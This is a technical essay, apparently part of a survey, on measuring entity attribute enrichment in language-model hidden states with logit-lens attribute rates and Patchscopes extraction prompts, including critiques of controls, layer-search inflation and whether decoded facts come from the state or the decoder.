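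The lower peak is more notable because the chance level was higher. The sets averaged 1,936 tokens and LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000, so uniform draws would score about 6 percent. Set sizes had a standard deviation of 1,036. A subject one standard deviation above the mean has a chance level of about 9 percent, and one the same distance below has about 3 percent. Some of the variation in attribute rate between subjects in such a study will therefore reflect how much text there is about them rather than the model.

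All ten instruction-tuned models had higher attribute rates than the original LLaMA-7B. Fierro and colleagues interpret this as better recall of the subject's attributes, and they connect it to the finding that most of the tuned models gave more consistent answers when a factual question was reworded. But a higher rate evidently doesn't guarantee more consistent answers, since two of the tuned models, trained on the Open Assistant and chain-of-thought datasets, were no more consistent than the original.

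The prompt format could also explain the higher rates. The tuned models received chat-formatted prompts with an instruction such as "Please finish the sentence" before the subject, while the original model received plain text. The state at the subject can draw on everything before it, so the instruction could have changed the top tokens. Giving each model the format that suited it was reasonable for comparing answers, but it makes it harder to tell whether training caused the difference in attribute rates.

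### A filtered rate for research topics

Sharma and colleagues adapted the attribute rate to research topics, such as "machine learning" and "reinforcement learning", in GPT-2 XL and the smaller GPT-2 medium. They wanted to see how further training on one field changes a model's internal knowledge.

They changed the measure in three ways. First, they removed stopwords and tokens of fewer than three characters from the model's ranking before taking the top 50, so that every counted token could match. Second, they built each topic's set from research-paper sentences similar in meaning to the topic, and kept only the most frequent tokens, about 1,200 per topic. Third, they rescaled the hidden state with the model's final layer normalisation before multiplying it by the output matrix, as the model does when making a prediction.

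The rates in GPT-2 XL were between 70 and 90 percent. Sharma and colleagues attribute the increase to choosing frequent, relevant tokens, whereas the Wikipedia sets include every word that passes the filter. Removing unmatchable tokens from the top 50 probably helped as well. The sets were about as large as those of Geva and colleagues, so the uniform chance level was still only about 2.4 percent and does little to explain the difference between 50 percent and 90.

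A high rate here may also be weak evidence that a state encodes the particular topic. The most frequent tokens for "machine learning" include "used", "methods" and "problem", which would fit almost any technical subject. For GPT-2 XL, Sharma and colleagues print the same 15 tokens for "reinforcement learning" and "policy optimization". If the full token sets for these two topics overlap about as much, a state that encodes one topic would score almost as well on the other.

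They also calculated how much probability the matching tokens receive:

$$\sum_{t \,\in\, T_k(h) \cap A} P(t)$$

This sum rises through the early and middle layers and starts to fall at around layer 30 of 48. Sharma and colleagues explain the fall by the model's main task, predicting the next token. After "machine learning", a likely next word is "is" or "are", and later layers give such words increasing probability. The rate can therefore be high while the sum is low. For example, a state could have 40 attributes among its top 50 filtered tokens and still give them almost no probability in total.

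The normalisation matters for this second measure. Without it, the attributes' total probability dropped abruptly in the last layers, which didn't match the model's output. Normalising made the change gradual, and the probabilities at the last layer then agreed with the model's own.

After GPT-2 XL was trained further on papers about artificial intelligence, both measures rose for topics in that field, mostly in the early to middle layers. Training the resulting model on texts about culture and the humanities then lowered both slightly, starting in the middle layers and more so in the later ones. The sets stayed the same throughout, so these differences reflect changes in the model. They show that the rate responds to what a model has learned, but the initial rise could come either from better enrichment of each topic or from a general shift towards the field's vocabulary, whatever the topic.

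The rate was much less useful for comparing models. Sharma and colleagues found that projecting intermediate states didn't work well for Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2, so they compared eight models at the last layer only. The last-layer rate had almost no correlation with the models' performance on questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written to test knowledge of artificial intelligence. This is unsurprising if the last layer mostly represents the next word.

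### Does the curve show enrichment or readability?

The main objection to the layer curves is that the logit lens is less reliable in early layers. If these layers encode attributes in a different form, the lens will miss them. The rate could rise across layers even if the number of attributes stayed the same, because the hidden states became easier to read.

Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the lens gives only an approximation, especially in early layers. They think this is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because the rate is low at the embedding layer and keeps rising over the last few layers, where the approximation is better.

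The first reason is fairly strong for GPT-2, which uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output. Because the lens needs no change of coordinates, a low rate at the embedding layer is informative. But the states can move away from those coordinates in the next layers and return later, so the argument doesn't show that the attributes are missing at layer 10.

The second reason supports some real growth in the late layers of GPT-2 and GPT-J, but it doesn't apply to LLaMA-7B, where the attribute rate falls over the last layers. That fall is evidence that the curve doesn't measure only how well the lens works, since such a curve should keep rising to the last layer.

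The knockout experiments avoid part of the problem because they compare normal and altered states at the same layer. The rate at layer 40 falls by 88 percent, which can't be explained by the lens working differently at layer 5 and layer 40. Removing the early MLPs could still have made the state less readable, but the simplest explanation is that they supply something the attributes at layer 40 depend on.

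The early layers seem to contribute most to the enrichment, yet the attributes become visible mainly in the middle and upper layers. In GPT-2 at layer 25, the top tokens for the iPod Classic are still words like "Edition", "Series" and "Mini", which would suit many products. "Apple" appears in the list for layer 35. Either the early MLPs write the attributes in a form that the lens can't yet decode, or they write something more basic, such as which product this is, and later layers turn it into attributes.

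Geva and colleagues also found that attention extracted the answer less often from early subject states than from enriched ones, but much more often from first-layer states than from the raw embeddings. This suggests that the early layers contain useful information, but it doesn't establish that the first layer already encodes the subject's attributes, because attention may need only the subject's identity to find the answer.

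The layer where the curve starts to climb is therefore better understood as the point where attributes become readable in the model's output vocabulary, and it is a poor estimate of where enrichment begins. One could test this by recalculating the curve with a lens that corrects for changes between layers, such as the refinement Anthropic's researchers used on recent Claude models. If the early rates rose sharply, changes in readability would explain much of the original trend.

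### Scoring a state against another entity's set

Even where the lens works well, a high rate doesn't show that the attributes belong to this entity in particular. A simple control is to score the same hidden state against the sets of other entities and subtract the average:

$$\Delta(h_s) = \mathrm{AR}_k(h_s, A_s) - \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{s' \in N} \mathrm{AR}_k(h_s, A_{s'})$$

Here $h_s$ is the state for the subject $s$, $A_s$ is the subject's own set, and $N$ is a group of other entities. The sets should be the same size because larger sets give higher rates.

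The choice of comparison group determines what the control can detect. GPT-2's printed tokens for the hockey player Mark Messier at layer 40 are "NHL", "Hockey", "Jr", "Canucks", "retired", "hockey", "Toronto", "Sr", "Islanders", "Leafs", "jersey" and "Oilers". Few of these would be in the iPod Classic's set, so comparing Messier with unrelated entities would give a large difference. That difference would show that the state is about hockey, or perhaps sport in general.

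Another hockey player's set would probably contain "NHL", "hockey", "retired" and "jersey", and possibly some of the team names. Messier played for the Canucks and the Oilers but not for the Islanders or the Leafs, so even the team names are only partly specific to him. If the difference nearly disappeared in this comparison, there would be little evidence that the state encodes Messier himself, however high its original rate.

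None of Geva et al., Fierro et al., Choe et al. or Sharma et al. reports this control. Geva et al.'s comparison between token positions is useful, but it tests something different because it varies the hidden state and keeps the attribute set fixed. It shows that attributes gather at the end of the name, and it would give the same result if every hockey player shared most of those attributes.

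## Prompts that extract attributes from a hidden state

The attribute rate counts matching words but doesn't show which fact each word stands for. "Toronto" is one of GPT-2's top tokens for Mark Messier, and it could stand for a birthplace, a team or an opponent. Attribute-extraction prompts avoid this by testing one fact at a time.

### The procedure

Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced this test as one use of Patchscopes. To find out whether New York City is decodable from the state for the United States, they would go through these steps:

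1. Run the model on a source text that contains "United States".
2. Save the hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$ at the entity's last token, "States", after layer $\ell$.
3. Start a second run on the prompt "The largest city in x", where "x" is a placeholder.
4. At layer $\ell^*$ of the second run, replace the state at "x" with the saved one:

$$\bar{h}_{x}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow h_i^{\ell}$$

5. Let the remaining layers finish, and generate up to 20 tokens.
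6. Count a success if the generated text includes "New York City".

The inserted state is the second run's only link to the source text. In the layers above $\ell^*$, the position of "x" can still attend to "The largest city in", so the model can combine the relation with the entity.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues sampled five source passages per entity from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and cut each one to a random window of up to 20 tokens around the name. Real passages test the name as it occurs in ordinary writing, but the words before the name can affect the result. For example, if the attribute is a country's largest city, the hidden state at "States" in "New York City is the largest city in the United States" can draw on the answer earlier in the sentence. Using five passages reduces the influence of such cases. Someone who only wants to test what the model associates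 with the name could avoid them by running the name alone.

### Choosing the layers, wording and placeholder

The experimenter chooses the source layer $\ell$, the target layer $\ell^*$, the wording of the prompt and the placeholder. GPT-J has 28 layers, so each prompt has 784 possible pairs of source and target layers.

*Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting with the same layer for source and target, and reports that later target layers are generally less useful. In GPT-J, too, extraction succeeded most often when both layers were early or in the middle.

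One reason is that "x" keeps its own states in the layers below the target layer. The model generates the first token from the patched position, but it can attend to these leftover states when it generates the second. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. In a related test, they had Vicuna 13B describe the state for Paris Hilton, inserting it at the same layer it came from. By the sixth layer the model described the socialite, but from the seventh onward it wrote things like "Placeholder for a variable or concept". A late target layer is probably also a problem because the inserted state overwrites whatever information the model had moved to "x" from "The largest city in", and few layers remain in which to move it again.

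The choice of source and target layers also matters, because a state from layer 25 may be very different from the vectors that layer 3 received in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats this as a general problem with Patchscopes and describes a method that avoids it by training the second model to decode inserted states. Without such training, a failed extraction is only weak evidence that the state lacks the fact, because the model may have been unable to use the vector at the layer where it was inserted.

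Wording has a smaller effect on average. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) re-tested the method on newer models and replaced prompts such as "The official currency of x" with close paraphrases such as "The monetary unit of x". With a single source layer, accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points, which is still a noticeable loss because single-layer scores were only around 10 percent. Individual answers changed more. For a passage about a New Zealand coin, the first wording produced the dirham of the United Arab Emirates and the second produced the peso. Trying several paraphrases for each relation would show whether a result depends on a particular wording.

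### Writing a prompt that tests the state

The relation should come first and the placeholder last, as in "The largest city in x", so that no prompt token follows the placeholder. In "x's largest city is", the tokens after "x" would attend to its original states in every layer below the target layer, so contamination would begin before the model generated anything. Hussein and colleagues also recommend late positions for this reason.

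The prompt's wording shouldn't give away the answer. "The birthplace of the Beatle x" would be a poor test of John Lennon's hidden state, since a model could get from "Beatle" to Liverpool without using the state. Even "the musician x" narrows the possibilities. Li and colleagues showed how much wording can interfere by putting wrong answers in prompts, as in "The official currency must be the", followed by an incorrect currency and then "x". These prompts generally led to wrong answers. For the New Zealand passage, a model trained to decode hidden states output that the currency was "indeed the Shekel".

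Worked examples in the prompt can cause similar trouble, because each one contains its own answer. The model may also continue the pattern with new entries, which could mention the object by accident. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used no examples when extracting attributes. For prompts that did include examples, they cut the generated text at the start of the next entry before searching it.

Even a neutral prompt has default answers. A model could well complete "The largest city in x" with "New York City" when "x" is just a letter, since the city is so prominent in English text. Two controls can detect this:

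- **The unpatched placeholder.** Run the same prompt with "x" left alone. If the text already includes New York City, finding it with the state for the United States means little.
- **Another entity's state.** Insert the state for Japan. The answer should change to Tokyo, and New York City should disappear.

The second control is stronger, because inserting any state could disturb the model and change its default answer. The other entity needs a different object for the relation. For example, Paul McCartney's state can't serve as a control for Lennon's birthplace, because both were born in Liverpool.

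*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used similar controls to test whether models choose a rhyme in advance. Patching in a state from a run with a different rhyme word made the model use the new rhyme in up to 96 percent of trials for Gemma-3-27B and 90 percent for Qwen3-32B. Patching in a vector of zeros, or a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather, gave rates near zero at every layer, so the effect depended on the particular state and wasn't a side effect of patching.

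With many entities, one can check every output against every other entity's answer. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this for a group of fine-tuned models, each with its own target word. "Book" appeared in 40 percent of the descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B models that had a different target. Much of the apparent success on "book" therefore came from how often the word appears regardless of the target. "Dollar" and "English" could cause the same problem in tests of currencies and languages.

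### The GPT-J experiment

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a different baseline, a linear probe, which is a classifier trained on hidden states with known labels. Their probe was a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number in the state and picks one label from a fixed list. They trained a separate probe for each layer of GPT-J.

The comparison covered 12 relations and 1,453 data points, all involving facts that GPT-J could complete from the plain name. The table gives the accuracy of each method in percent, averaged over source layers:

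| Relation | Probe | Extraction prompt | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food's country of origin | 5.1 | 63.8 | prompt |
| Company's chief executive | 5.0 | 47.8 | prompt |
| Task done by a tool | 10.1 | 48.1 | prompt |
| Fruit's outside colour | 35.5 | 71.0 | prompt |
| Country's currency | 17.7 | 51.0 | prompt |
| Substance's phase | 73.8 | 91.9 | prompt |
| Product's company | 58.9 | 63.2 | neither |
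| Star's constellation | 17.5 | 18.4 | neither |
| Fruit's inside colour | 37.4 | 38.0 | neither |
| Athlete's position | 75.9 | 72.2 | neither |
| Athlete's sport | 53.8 | 46.3 | neither |
| Object's category | 65.6 | 54.8 | probe |

Without any training data, the prompts did significantly better on six relations and significantly worse on one. This was good evidence that a model can still produce many of the entity's attributes from a hidden state outside its original context, though the experiment dates from 2024 and used a model from 2021.

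The largest gaps reflect the probe's limits as much as the contents of the hidden states. A probe can choose only labels that were in its training data. Since nearly every company in the dataset has a different chief executive, the right name for a company in the test data would usually be missing from the training data. The same problem probably explains why the probe scored zero on seven further relations, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues left out of the main comparison. On two of these, countries' largest cities and their capitals, the prompts scored 67.8 percent and 61.6 percent, so a score of zero for the probe doesn't mean that a state lacks the information.

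The probe may also have scored low because it is linear. Hernandez and colleagues had found that a linear function poorly approximates how GPT-J maps a company to its chief executive, or a tool to its task. A linear probe would struggle with both relations even with more data, whereas an extraction prompt can use the model's nonlinear layers.

The statistical tests are also weaker evidence than they appear. They paired the two methods' accuracies layer by layer, so the sample consists of layers instead of entities. Neighbouring layers hold similar states and aren't independent, which makes the reported p-values (below 0.00001 for the six wins) too small. The tests don't measure how the result would vary with a different set of companies or countries.

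The prompts consistently beat the probe in early layers and usually matched or beat it in middle layers. Almost all the cases where they did worse came from late source layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that late states shift towards predicting the next token, so other attributes may still be in the state but are harder for the model to access. They cite a linear decoder that kept its accuracy in late layers only when the next word was the object.

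### Counting success at any target layer

The table's scores use a generous rule. For each source layer, Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted the state at every target layer in turn and counted a success if any of the resulting texts included the object. GPT-J therefore had 28 attempts of up to 20 tokens each, while the probe made only one prediction.

Suppose the model mentions the object by chance in a fraction $p$ of attempts. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in $L$ attempts would be

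$$1 - (1 - p)^{L}$$

With $p$ at 2 percent, the formula gives 2 percent for one target layer, 13 percent for seven, 25 percent for 14 and 43 percent for 28. For a model with 80 layers it would give 80 percent, so the rule also favours deeper models. Neighbouring target layers often produce similar text, so the true figure is lower and should lie between $p$ and the formula's result.

The inflation is worst for relations with few possible answers. A substance is a solid, liquid or gas, and 28 short texts about it could easily include all three words. The relation between a substance and its phase had the highest score in the table. Hernandez and colleagues gave a random-guessing baseline for each relation, but a fair baseline would have to allow one guess per target layer.

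Li and colleagues measured how often a model names the right attribute without receiving a hidden state. They invented a group of people and assigned them favourite foods, sports and board games in a shuffled order, so that nobody could infer the answers from the names. They then prompted Llama 3.1 8B about each person in plain text, once for each of its layers, and counted a success if any reply was right. The model had never learned about these people, yet it scored 19 percent on both sports and board games. When they inserted hidden states from a copy that had learned the facts into a model that hadn't, it scored 24 percent on sports and 27 percent on board games, so most of that score could come from guessing. Both methods scored zero on favourite foods, probably because a lucky guess is less likely when there are more possible answers.

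The same paper reports results for a much stricter procedure, which show how much a reported accuracy can depend on the search over layers. Under the any-layer rule, averaged over the first 15 source layers, Llama 3.1 scored 31 percent on countries' currencies and 73 percent on athletes' sports. With only the state from layer 15 inserted, and only at the first target layer, it scored 11 and 16 percent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the any-layer rule, because the source layers changed too and the first target layer may be a bad match for layer 15.

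Searching the text for the object also introduces errors. Li and colleagues found a "correct" answer that was only part of a longer word, an error that matching whole words would have avoided. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that text generated from shallow layers is often noisy and can mention an entity by accident. They filtered such output by sentence similarity and reported results with and without the filter.

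Researchers can still search over layers and avoid most of the inflation by choosing the target layer on one group of entities and testing it on another. Alternatively, they can report the share of target layers that produce the object, so that a hit at one of 28 layers counts for less than hits at 20. If they use the any-layer rule, they should apply it to the controls as well. For example, if the control state for Japan leads to New York City at one of 28 target layers, the same result with the state for the United States is no evidence of enrichment.

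Scores can also vary between runs of the same test. When Li and colleagues ran their evaluation one job at a time instead of in parallel on separate processors, the average score for Llama 3.1 rose from 38 to 49 percent. A ten-point gap between two kinds of hidden state would be hard to interpret without repeated runs.

### A score for one entity

The GPT-J table gives an accuracy for each relation, averaged over many entities. To study the enrichment of one entity, one can regroup the same results and calculate the share of its known facts that the prompts extract at each source layer:

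$$E_{\ell}(e) = \frac{1}{|F_e|} \sum_{(r,\,o) \in F_e} \mathbf{1}\left[\, o \in G_r(h_e^{\ell}) \,\right]$$

$F_e$ is the list of facts about entity $e$ that the model can complete from the name, each with a relation $r$ and an object $o$. $G_r(h_e^{\ell})$ is the text the model generates from the prompt for $r$ with the entity's state from layer $\ell$ inserted. The bracket equals 1 if the text includes $o$ and 0 otherwise.

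For John Lennon, one might start with five facts: his birthplace, birth year, second wife, elder son and early band. If the model can't complete "The early band of John Lennon" with "the Quarrymen", one drops that fact and keeps the other four. The results below are invented to show the calculation. They are for the hidden states of "Lennon" in GPT-J, each inserted at the layer it came from.

| Prompt | Object | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Layer 24 | McCartney's state, layer 12 |
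|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The birthplace of x | Liverpool | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The birth year of x | 1940 | no | no | no | no |
| The second wife of x | Yoko Ono | no | yes | yes | no |
| The elder son of x | Julian | no | yes | no | no |
| **Score** | | **25%** | **75%** | **50%** | **25%** |

At layer 12 the score is 75 percent, but McCartney's state, the control, also produces Liverpool. Subtracting the control leaves 50 percentage points, which come from Yoko Ono and Julian. At layer 4 the only success is Liverpool. This is consistent with the model having identified a member of the Beatles but not which one, though confirming that would require testing McCartney's state from layer 4 as well.

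The model has learned Lennon's birth year, but the prompt did not extract it. The hidden state may not allow the model to recover the year, or the prompt may work badly for years in general. Testing the same prompt on other musicians would help, because if it fails for all of them, its failure for Lennon is not evidence about his hidden state.

With four facts, the score moves in steps of 25 points. Averaging over many entities makes the curve smoother, but requires choosing whether to give each entity or each fact equal weight. If each fact gets equal weight, entities with long lists of facts dominate the result.

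Scores for different kinds of entity are not directly comparable either, because some relations are easier to extract than others. The GPT-J accuracies average about 60 percent for a country's capital, largest city and currency, but about 35 percent for a superhero's civilian identity and archenemy. A superhero could therefore score much lower than a country just because its relations are harder to extract. Comparing entities on the same relations avoids this.

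The calculation doesn't require the source text to name the entity. One could instead insert the state from the end of "the performer of Imagine" and keep the prompts for Lennon. One would then have to remove Yoko Ono from the list, since she is also linked to the song.

### How it compares with the attribute rate

Neither method requires training, but extraction needs a prompt for each relation. The attribute rate usually relies on a bag of words, and extraction usually relies on a list of facts, so each method inherits the strengths and gaps of its list.

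The main advantage of extraction prompts is in early layers, where the logit lens is unreliable. An extraction prompt can succeed much earlier because the model's remaining layers process the state first. But those layers may supply New York City themselves, so an early success is harder to interpret.

In GPT-J's late layers, the attribute rate at the end of a name keeps rising to almost 50 percent, while extraction gets worse. The two studies used different attributes, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they support the view that late states still contain attributes. The output matrix normally receives late states but an early target layer doesn't, so extraction may get worse largely because of where researchers insert the state. A drop in only one of the two measures is therefore weak evidence that late states no longer contain the attributes.

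Extraction also works for answers of several tokens, which the logit lens can't show as one item. But a text of up to 20 tokens has more room for accidental matches. When prompted for the company behind a PlayStation product, Llama 3.1 went on to mention Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo in one of the completions that Li and colleagues printed. Without a length limit, that text would count as correct for any of the three.

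The attribute rate takes far less computation than extraction prompts. One run of the model provides the states at every layer, and each state then needs only a multiplication by the output matrix. Testing Lennon's four facts in GPT-J with prompts would take 3,136 completions of up to 20 tokens each for every pair of layers, or 112 if the source and target layers are always the same. Li and colleagues tested 3,636 examples from six relations with 15 source layers and 32 target layers, or about 1.7 million completions. They put the computing time at roughly 102 hours on A100 processors for each model.

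## Whether the decoded fact comes from the hidden state or from the decoder

Suppose researchers insert the hidden state for France into the prompt "The capital city of x" and the model outputs "Paris". The state may have contained Paris, or it may have contained only enough to identify France, and the layers above the insertion point then retrieved the capital as they would for any prompt about France. The decoder (the run of the model that completes the extraction prompt) normally has the same parameters as the model under study, so it stores the same facts.

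Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the patch "can augment the representation with additional information". They write that a successful extraction means the model can get from the state to the attribute without the original context, not that the state explicitly encodes the attribute. They tested only facts that GPT-J, the decoder, could already complete from the plain name, so the decoder may have supplied part of the answer in any successful extraction.

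### Three explanations of a correct answer

A correct answer has at least three possible explanations, which differ in how much the decoder contributes. The last column of the table gives a control for each. If extraction under that control still succeeds more often than guessing would, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete.

| Explanation | What the state provides | What the decoder adds | Control |
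|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving words | the input text, such as "France" | which country this is, and its capital | keep the text the same, change what the source model knows, and see whether the answer changes to match |
| Identified entity | which entity the text refers to | the capital | use a decoder that never learned the fact |
| Loaded attribute | Paris itself | the wording of the answer | use a source model that never learned the fact |

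Whether a hidden state identifies an entity or preserves only the input words matters most when the entity is described rather than named. If the state at the end of "the performer of Imagine" preserves only those words, the decoder can infer that they refer to John Lennon and then supply his birthplace, Liverpool. The extraction would succeed even though the original run had never identified Lennon.

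Identifying an entity is not sharply distinct from encoding its attributes. A state could identify Lennon by encoding that he was a Beatle who married Yoko Ono, and the decoder could infer his birthplace from that. The state would then contain some of his attributes but not others, so a control that shows whether one attribute came from the state or the decoder wouldn't show this for the rest.

### Answering from the text alone

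Li and colleagues asked whether the usual tests require a hidden state at all. They took six relations that Ghandeharioun and colleagues had used and compared three ways of answering, with Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B:

- An extraction prompt receives the state of the last token.
- Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the states of all the tokens into a decoder that researchers have fine-tuned to answer questions about hidden states.
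- In the text-only baseline, the model reads the original passage followed by the extraction prompt, and receives no state from another run.

The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Relation | Extraction prompt | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 31 | 79 | 82 |
| Food's country of origin | 21 | 45 | 58 |
| Athlete's position | 41 | 66 | 59 |
| Athlete's sport | 73 | 84 | 76 |
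| Product's company | 32 | 67 | 67 |
| Star's constellation | 28 | 41 | 43 |
| **Average, Llama 3.1 8B** | **38** | **64** | **64** |
| **Average, Ministral 8B** | **27** | **61** | **68** |

On average, neither method did better than giving the model the text. LIT did significantly better on athletes' positions and sports with Llama, but its training also teaches it to answer briefly, which helps when only the first 20 tokens count.

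Li and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can show whether processing has removed information about the input, but not whether the model has added knowledge of its own. This is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, but it isn't evidence that hidden states lack attributes. The text-only model also builds its own hidden state for "France" as it processes the name, so any enrichment would happen in that run too. The text-only score is therefore closer to a measure of what the model knows than of where that knowledge is located.

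The lower scores of the extraction prompts are also hard to interpret. The prompts received one vector, while the baseline received a whole passage that could contain clues. For example, one passage about paella mentions the Balearic Islands when the expected answer is Spain. The ranking also isn't stable for every relation. In the repeat run that raised the extraction prompts' average to 49 percent, the prompts scored 86 percent on athletes' sports, ten points above the text-only baseline.

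### Rebuilding the text from the hidden state

Li and colleagues tested whether input words preserved in the hidden states could explain the successes. They trained separate models, called inverters, to reconstruct the input text from hidden states at layer 15, using 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text. A language model then answered the extraction prompt from the reconstructed text, without access to the hidden state.

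Given the hidden states of all tokens, the inverter reproduced the input almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share. Given only the last token's state, the best score was 13. One inverter turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", keeping the event and year but changing the stadium.

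Even these poor reconstructions yielded many correct answers. The table compares the reconstructions with extraction prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent. The inverter was T5-Base, a small model that reconstructed text better than Llama did.

| Relation | Extraction, any target layer | Extraction, state from layer 15 at one target layer | Rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 31 | 11 | 44 |
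| Food's country of origin | 21 | 9 | 25 |
| Athlete's position | 41 | 8 | 21 |
| Athlete's sport | 73 | 16 | 49 |
| Product's company | 32 | 7 | 39 |
| Star's constellation | 28 | 6 | 5 |

Rebuilt text did better than the any-layer extraction score on three relations and worse on the other three. On constellations it scored 5 percent against 28, but the extraction prompts had 32 attempts per state, and their advantage disappears with only one. The gap therefore may not mean that the state contains something the inverter missed. Compared with LIT, which uses the states of all tokens, rebuilt text scored about as well or better on four relations and 8 points lower on the two about athletes.

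These results show that surviving words are enough to explain much of the measured success, but not that a decoder rebuilds the text. The inverter's reconstruction might also contain loaded attributes. If the state for a PlayStation product encodes "Sony", the inverter could write "Sony" into its reconstruction, and the answering model would then have the answer in its input. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely because they trained the inverters to reproduce the input exactly. Yet in the stadium example, an inverter substituted a related name when it couldn't recover the right one.

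A failed reconstruction is weak evidence too, since a better inverter may succeed. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) rewarded an inverter for producing text from which another model could answer questions about the original passage. Text rebuilt from single last-token states of Llama 3.1 8B scored up to 0.624 out of 1. On the same questions, an untrained Patchscopes decoder scored 0.027 and the best earlier trained decoder scored 0.492. The top-scoring inverter was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so a different model can be used to read Llama's states. The questions were about what the passages said, so the result is about preserved text, not enrichment. It suggests that Li and colleagues' reconstructions underestimate how much text one state preserves.

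There is also a theoretical reason why surviving words are so hard to exclude. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost never lead to the same final state at the last token. For prompts $s$ and $s'$ and parameters $\theta$, they consider the squared distance between the two states:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

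This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which randomly chosen parameters have zero probability of landing in. It can't be zero everywhere, because some parameters give the two prompts different states. Random initialisation therefore avoids collisions with probability one, and the proof shows that gradient descent doesn't create them. The researchers also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models.

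In principle, then, the last state always identifies the whole prompt. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that different prompts produce last states different enough for a decoder to distinguish, so it is consistent with Morand and colleagues' finding that inverters often fail to recover a name from its last token. Nikolaou and colleagues' exact recovery method needs the states at every position, and they leave recovery from the last state alone to future work. A failed inversion test shows only that a particular inverter didn't find the words, not that they are gone. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to change what the models know.

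### Giving the source model and the decoder different facts

A decoder can't supply a fact it has never learned, so Li and colleagues tested the methods on their 72 invented people, each with six attributes such as a country and a favourite food. They fine-tuned a source model on 500 generated biographies and interviews per person. They ran this model on "My name is" followed by the person's name, and passed the resulting hidden states to a decoder that had not seen these texts.

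The dataset has three versions. In the plausible version, the facts fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing. The fantasy version replaces everything with invented words, so Thexyx Wyryx comes from Lumina and likes to eat Braiseroast.

| Accuracy on the person's country, Llama 3.1 8B | Plausible | Shuffled | Fantasy |
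|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction prompt | 17% | 9% | 0% |
| LIT | 72% | 3% | 0% |
| Text only | 36% | 2% | 0% |

In the fantasy version, all three methods scored zero on all six attributes. The source model had learned the facts and completed direct prompts about them with 50 to 92 percent accuracy, depending on the attribute.

Li and colleagues also took the states from the model trained on shuffled facts and scored the decoder's answers against the original, plausible facts instead of the shuffled ones. LIT's accuracy on countries rose from 3 to 94 percent. For extraction prompts, accuracy rose from 10 to 39 percent on music and from 24 to 41 percent on sports. The decoder often gave the answers a person's name would suggest rather than the facts the source model had learned. The state had kept the name, or something close to it, and the decoder supplied the facts associated with it.

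The zeros in the fantasy version are less informative than they look, because a decoder never trained on the word "Braiseroast" would have trouble producing it even if the state contained a vector for it. Li and colleagues reduced this problem with a larger fantasy set of 200 people and at most ten values per attribute. They trained the source model on facts about all 200 people and the decoder on facts about 160, which gave the decoder the vocabulary. On the other 40 people, extraction prompts averaged 35 percent, LIT 24 percent, and a linear probe on the states 25 percent.

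These successes could mean that the attributes were loaded, since the decoder had never learned them, but they could also be guesses. Always naming the most common value would score at least 10 percent, and more if some values were more common than others. The extraction prompts also had 32 attempts each, as before.

Li and colleagues then reversed the mismatch by giving the fantasy-trained decoder states from the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been trained on any of these people. A decoder that only translated what was in the state should have failed, but this one averaged 37 percent with extraction prompts and 27 percent with LIT, slightly more than when the source model had been trained on the people. None of these correct answers can come from attributes loaded into the state. The averages from the two tests aren't strictly comparable, because the reversed test used people the decoder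 had been trained on. Testing people neither model had been trained on would show how much of each score comes from guessing.

A related experiment isolates the source model's contribution better. Li and colleagues used the shuffled facts, which consist of ordinary words, and inserted states from the first ten layers into a prompt that asks for a description of the person. The share of descriptions containing the right attribute was:

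| Which models had learned the facts | Accuracy across layers 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1–3% |
| Source model only | 2–3% |
| Source model and decoder | 19–35% |

Teaching the facts to the source model alone made almost no difference. This strongly suggests that success in these tests usually depends on the decoder's knowledge. It is weaker evidence that the source model hadn't added the attributes to its hidden state, because untrained decoding may fail to express an association that fine-tuning has changed. Teaching both models the same facts could also help the decoder recognise them in the hidden state.

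They also replaced the name with a description, which is closer to the case of "the performer of Imagine". The source text listed a person's country and tastes and ended with "Their name is". When both models had learned the shuffled facts, the decoder produced the full name from states in layers 20 to 31 in 15 to 19 percent of cases. When the decoder had learned the plausible facts instead, it never produced the full name, although it had learned all the names. The matched decoder may therefore have finished identifying the person itself. The mismatched decoder produced part of the name in up to 14 percent of cases in the last layers, where the source model was about to write the first name. Earlier versions of the test that left out "Their name is" scored zero.

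### Facts that do pass from one model to another

Later work with trained decoders has had more success. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on about a million examples, including predictions of nearby text and questions about a model's instructions. They repeated the shuffled test with 100 invented people. On three open models, the trained decoders were about 14 percent accurate, compared with about 5 percent for an untrained decoder. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy reached 35 percent.

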